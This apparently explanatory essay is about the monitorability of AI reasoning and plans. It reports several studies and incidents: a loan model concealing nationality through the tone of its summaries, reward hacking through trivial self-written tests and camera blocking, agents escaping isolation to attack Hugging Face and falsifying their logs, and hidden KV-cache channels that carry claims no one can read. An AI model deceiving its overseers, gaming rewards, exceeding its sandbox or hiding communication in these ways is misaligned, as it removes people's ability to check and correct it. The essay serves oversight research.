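*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, focuses on results rather than design. It asks developers to give outsiders access to chains of thought and to publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithfully it reflects the reasoning, how well monitors detect misbehavior from it, and how much the text helps them. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published all four.

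Access to Astra's reasoning was a practical problem in the tests. OpenAI's ordinary interface gives users summaries of the reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in some long cybersecurity tests.

Tests of monitorability also can't fully replace information about design. When OpenAI asked it to, Astra could make itself look less monitorable but not more, so a future model might be able to distort the results. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that tests alone will overestimate safety, and suggests that companies make commitments about both monitorability and architecture.

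Before Redwood Research published its proposal, OpenAI had committed in the system card not to accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It didn't specify the limit, but said it planned to share more about its approach in the coming months.

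## What can an overseer read and reject when plans are written outside the model?

A scaffold that searches over written plans can show an overseer the plans it considered and their scores, and it can wait for approval before acting. A looped model that compares plans in its hidden states shows none of this unless someone can decode the states. But a readable plan can still mislead, and picking the highest-scoring plan from many makes that more likely.

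### Where an overseer can step in

Suppose a delivery company's scaffold generates ten routes and a manager reads them before the van leaves. The manager can reject the chosen route if it crosses a bridge too weak for the van.

The losing routes are useful too. If three of them cross the weak bridge, the model probably lacks information about weight limits, and the manager has learned this without any harm.

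The manager can also inspect the ranking rule. If it is a few lines of code, anyone can check whether it includes the five-minute penalty for changing roads. If a separate model does the scoring, nobody can read its rule, but the manager can give it pairs of invented routes that differ in one respect and see which one it scores higher. The company can also replace the scoring model without retraining the generator.

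Finally, ordinary software can hold the chosen plan until a person approves it, then block any action the plan doesn't include. This only works if the plan is specific, because approving "deliver the parcel by the most efficient route" leaves every important decision to the model.

### Rules that people write and rules that training finds

When a network searches internally, training determines how it scores plans. The term mesa-optimizer, which Taufeeque and colleagues applied to their Sokoban network, comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Hubinger and colleagues call the measure that training uses to select a network the *base objective*, and the measure that the network uses to select its own outputs the *mesa-objective*. Programmers specify only the base objective. Training then looks for parameters

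θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here π_θ is the behavior of a network with parameters θ, and E is an average over the training situations. Training depends on the mesa-objective O_mesa only through the behavior it produces, so it can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that produce the same behavior.

Suppose an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It would score equally well whether it had learned to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it might skilfully find its way to the furniture.

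The Sokoban network is a mild real example, because it ignores its training penalty for extra steps when it compares routes. Taufeeque and colleagues had to work out the network's mechanism to discover this, whereas a scaffold's programmer could have checked the scoring code.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building search into a system as ordinary code might reduce the pressure on the network to learn its own. They explain the pressure with a toy model, in which training produces a network that does an amount of search

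x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x)) / N + x].

P is the total effort available in training, N is the number of different situations the network will face, and f(x) is the training effort needed to produce a network that can do x units of search. Training has to spread the remaining effort, P − f(x), over all N situations, but the network can use all x units of search on each situation. If f(x) were x², for example, the best amount of search would be N/2, provided that P is large enough. A network that faces 100 situations would then do ten times as much search as one that faces 10. If a scaffold already searches, the network gains less from searching too, though it may still gain something.

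Hubinger and colleagues also point out that an evaluator trained on examples can go wrong in unfamiliar situations, even when a programmer wrote the search around it. If the fastest routes in its training data all used the ring road, the evaluator might have learned to reward using the ring road rather than speed. This is the same as the red-door problem, but people can test for it directly when the evaluator is separate.

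### Hidden reasons behind a readable plan

The generator and the evaluator are usually language models, and nobody can read what happens inside their forward passes. GPT-6 Astra can do about seven dependent steps of arithmetic without writing anything, so a plan it writes may rest on a calculation that isn't in the text. A judge model can also give a plan eight out of ten and add an explanation that had little to do with how it reached the score.

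*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a clear example of text that hides the real reason for a decision. The researchers trained a language model to review invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. A second model penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time.

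After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made better decisions than it could have made without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. In one case, it summarised the same teacher's application twice, once with the applicant as Welsh and once as English, with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 both times. The Welsh applicant's summary included a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the English applicant's included a warning about an extremely low margin that needed careful consideration.

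Someone who read either summary alone would probably find nothing suspicious. Farquhar and colleagues exposed the problem by changing only the nationality in the applications and rerunning the model, which made its decisions much worse. An overseer can test a scaffold in the same way, by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and comparing the new plans with the old ones. But this takes extra runs, and the overseer has to suspect the right detail.

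The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. A plan can therefore omit its real basis even when training doesn't reward the omission.

### The best-scoring plan out of 1,000

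Suppose a scaffold generates 1,000 plans and a judge model scores each out of 100. The scores of the 999 sound plans follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the best of them will typically score about 82. The remaining plan is harmful but has a feature that the judge overrates, and the higher it scores, the more likely it is to come first.

| Judge's score for the harmful plan | Chance that it comes first |
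|---|---|
| 80 | 26% |
| 85 | 79% |
| 90 | 97% |

Even if the judge scored the other 999 plans quite accurately, this one mistake would usually decide the result. If one in 1,000 of the plans the model writes is harmful in this way, a scaffold that generated only ten plans would have about a 1% chance of including one. Gao and colleagues measured a related effect in trained scorers, which can pick worse answers when they choose from more candidates.

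Having a person approve the winning plan provides less protection than it might seem. Suppose the judge gives the harmful plan 90 and the person would notice the harm nine times out of ten. The person would then approve the harmful plan in about one run in ten, because the search selects it almost every time. If the scaffold instead picked one of the 1,000 plans at random, the same person would approve a harmful plan about once in 10,000 runs. The person may also notice the harm less than nine times out of ten, since whatever earned the plan a high score might persuade the person too.

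Selecting less aggressively can reduce the risk. A 2015 proposal called *quantilization* aims for a plan that does fairly well instead of the one with the highest score. If the scaffold picked at random from the top 100 plans, the harmful one would be chosen only 1% of the time, but the average score of the chosen plan would fall from over 80 to about 68. Farquhar and colleagues note that it is hard to know how far down the ranking to go. A second evaluator could also check the leading plans, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

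### Approving a step before its results are known

A system trained on the results of its plans may learn to make those results look good, even though judging results seems more objective than judging beforehand whether a plan looks sensible. Getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want is called *reward hacking*. It is especially hard to notice when it takes several steps that each look harmless.

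MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method meant to prevent this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose each action for its own reward and for the rewards that come later:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of distant rewards. MONA drops all the later terms and trains each action on

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ.

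The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The model can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps that make sense to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a coding task in which a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Suppose correct tests earn 0.1 and the program earns the share of tests it passes. With thorough tests, the program might pass 60%, for a total of 0.7. With easy tests, it might pass them all, for 1.1. Ordinary training would therefore favor easy tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

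Models given ordinary training wrote correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as a set in which every answer was the same. They scored well on their own tests and badly on a thorough held-out set. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but higher on the thorough set. In the loan task, decisions under MONA were about as accurate as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect them.

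The third experiment used a simple simulated room. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the task. Agents trained to look many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, which earned twice the reward. The MONA agent didn't learn to do this. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the quality of the approval and found that when it was poor, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task. Even then, they could find an intermediate number of steps at which it did the task without cheating.

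### Why checking each step isn't enough

The idea of rewarding steps predates MONA. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) studied it as a way to give a model more detailed feedback on its reasoning than a mark for the final answer. The usual tool is a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that scoring each step doesn't prevent cheating if training also credits early steps for later success. The model then learns to produce steps that look good and lead to a high final reward, by whatever means. Their experiments support this, because the ordinarily trained models cheated despite receiving exactly the same ratings for each step as the MONA models.

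The approval also has to be a real prediction. In one version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the approval with a check of the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The summaries soon conveyed nationality through their tone again, even under MONA. A prediction market, where people bet on how well a plan will do, could fail similarly. Traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary and bet on the summary's success without telling anyone about the signal.

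MONA is a training method, but it also matters for scaffolds in which people approve plans. If the company later trains its plan generator on the approved plans that succeeded, it rewards plans that look acceptable and work for any reason, including reasons the approvers missed. Training on the approvals alone would avoid that particular incentive.

The main drawback of MONA is that a model can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players. Training with MONA would probably never have produced it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval would lead to the best possible strategy, but real overseers can't give perfect approval. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think people can still find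 and fix most reward hacking.

MONA also doesn't help with cheating that takes only one step. A model can still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, or win approval for its next step with a misleading argument. A developer therefore has to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. If a person approves a 50-page plan all at once, the whole plan is one step, and a trick could easily go unnoticed. Splitting it into 200 steps makes each one easier to check but requires 200 approvals.

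### More text than anyone can read

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

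Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. If they had spent eight hours a day only reading messages, they would have had about seven seconds per message. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. A person would need roughly 50 hours to read one million tokens.

The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The web version of Redwood Research's report explains how this limited the findings. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check and often failed to highlight the most important points. They also made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't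 rule out that it had misled them.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases METR found were all small experiments, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. An overseer who relies on a scaffold's log therefore needs to keep the log where the agents can't change it.

Even so, readable text made the investigation possible. The agents' written reasoning showed that many knew they were going beyond their task, and why they joined in anyway. Three people reconstructed a complicated incident in days, which they could hardly have done from hidden states alone.

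A system of many agents can be hard to follow even when each agent has a readable log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the reasoning behind a decision may be spread over many agents, so no single log contains all of it, and piecing it together can be too much for a human reviewer. The paper also warns that monitoring the messages could push agents to write them in code words if the overseer's rules conflict with the agents' goals.

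Reading a random sample of plans takes less work than reading them all, but it reliably finds only common problems. If 10% of 1,000 plans contain a flaw, a reviewer who reads 50 of them is almost certain to see it. If only one plan contains it, the chance is 5%. So the reviewer should read the plans that the scaffold is about to carry out, as well as a random sample of the rest.

### Agents that exchange hidden states

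Most multi-agent systems still communicate in ordinary language, as *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes. This takes time, because one agent has to turn its hidden states into text and the next has to process that text from the beginning. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists methods that skip the text and instead send averaged word representations, hidden states or the KV cache, which holds the keys and values a model has stored for earlier tokens.

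*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, which removes almost all of the text. One arrangement uses four agents, a planner, critic, refiner and solver. If they worked in text, they would leave a record of the plan, the objections to it and the changes made in response. Instead, each agent produces up to 80 continuous thoughts and passes its whole KV cache to the next, and only the solver writes text.

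The method needs no training. The last hidden state of an ordinary model isn't in the right form to be its next input, so LatentMAS multiplies it by a matrix,

W_a ≈ W_out⁺ W_in,

where W_in turns tokens into hidden states, W_out turns hidden states into word scores, and ⁺ marks an approximate inverse. The operator calculates the matrix once from the model's existing parameters. Anyone running an open model could therefore replace readable messages with hidden ones, even if its developers had trained it to reason in text.

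This also greatly increases opaque serial depth. In a model with 36 layers, three agents that take 80 hidden steps each could run up to 3 × 80 × 36 = 8,640 layers of dependent computation before the fourth agent writes any text.

Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens than agents that exchanged text, and it ran about four times as fast. Its accuracy was up to 14.6% higher than a single model's, but on average only 2.8% to 4.6% higher than that of agents that exchanged text.

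The thoughts that the agents exchange may contribute little to the gain in accuracy. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by giving the receiving agent the KV cache from a different question. On school mathematics, science and medical questions, this changed the main models' accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points. On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have benefited from having a normal-looking cache, whatever question it came from.

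Cheng and colleagues also showed that the channel can carry information. They gave the sender a short list of made-up names and code words, then asked the receiver which name went with a certain word. With the right cache, an 8-billion-parameter model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache that didn't contain the answer, it got about a quarter right, as expected from guessing among four options. When it received the cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched that question's list. An agent could therefore pass on a claim, true or false, and the next agent would act on it with no transcript for people to read.

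A developer who keeps messages in text therefore loses a lot of speed but, on the tests so far, not much accuracy. Asking the agents to write a summary alongside their hidden messages wouldn't restore what the overseer lost, because the next agent would act on the hidden states, and the summary could leave out the part that mattered, as the loan summaries did.
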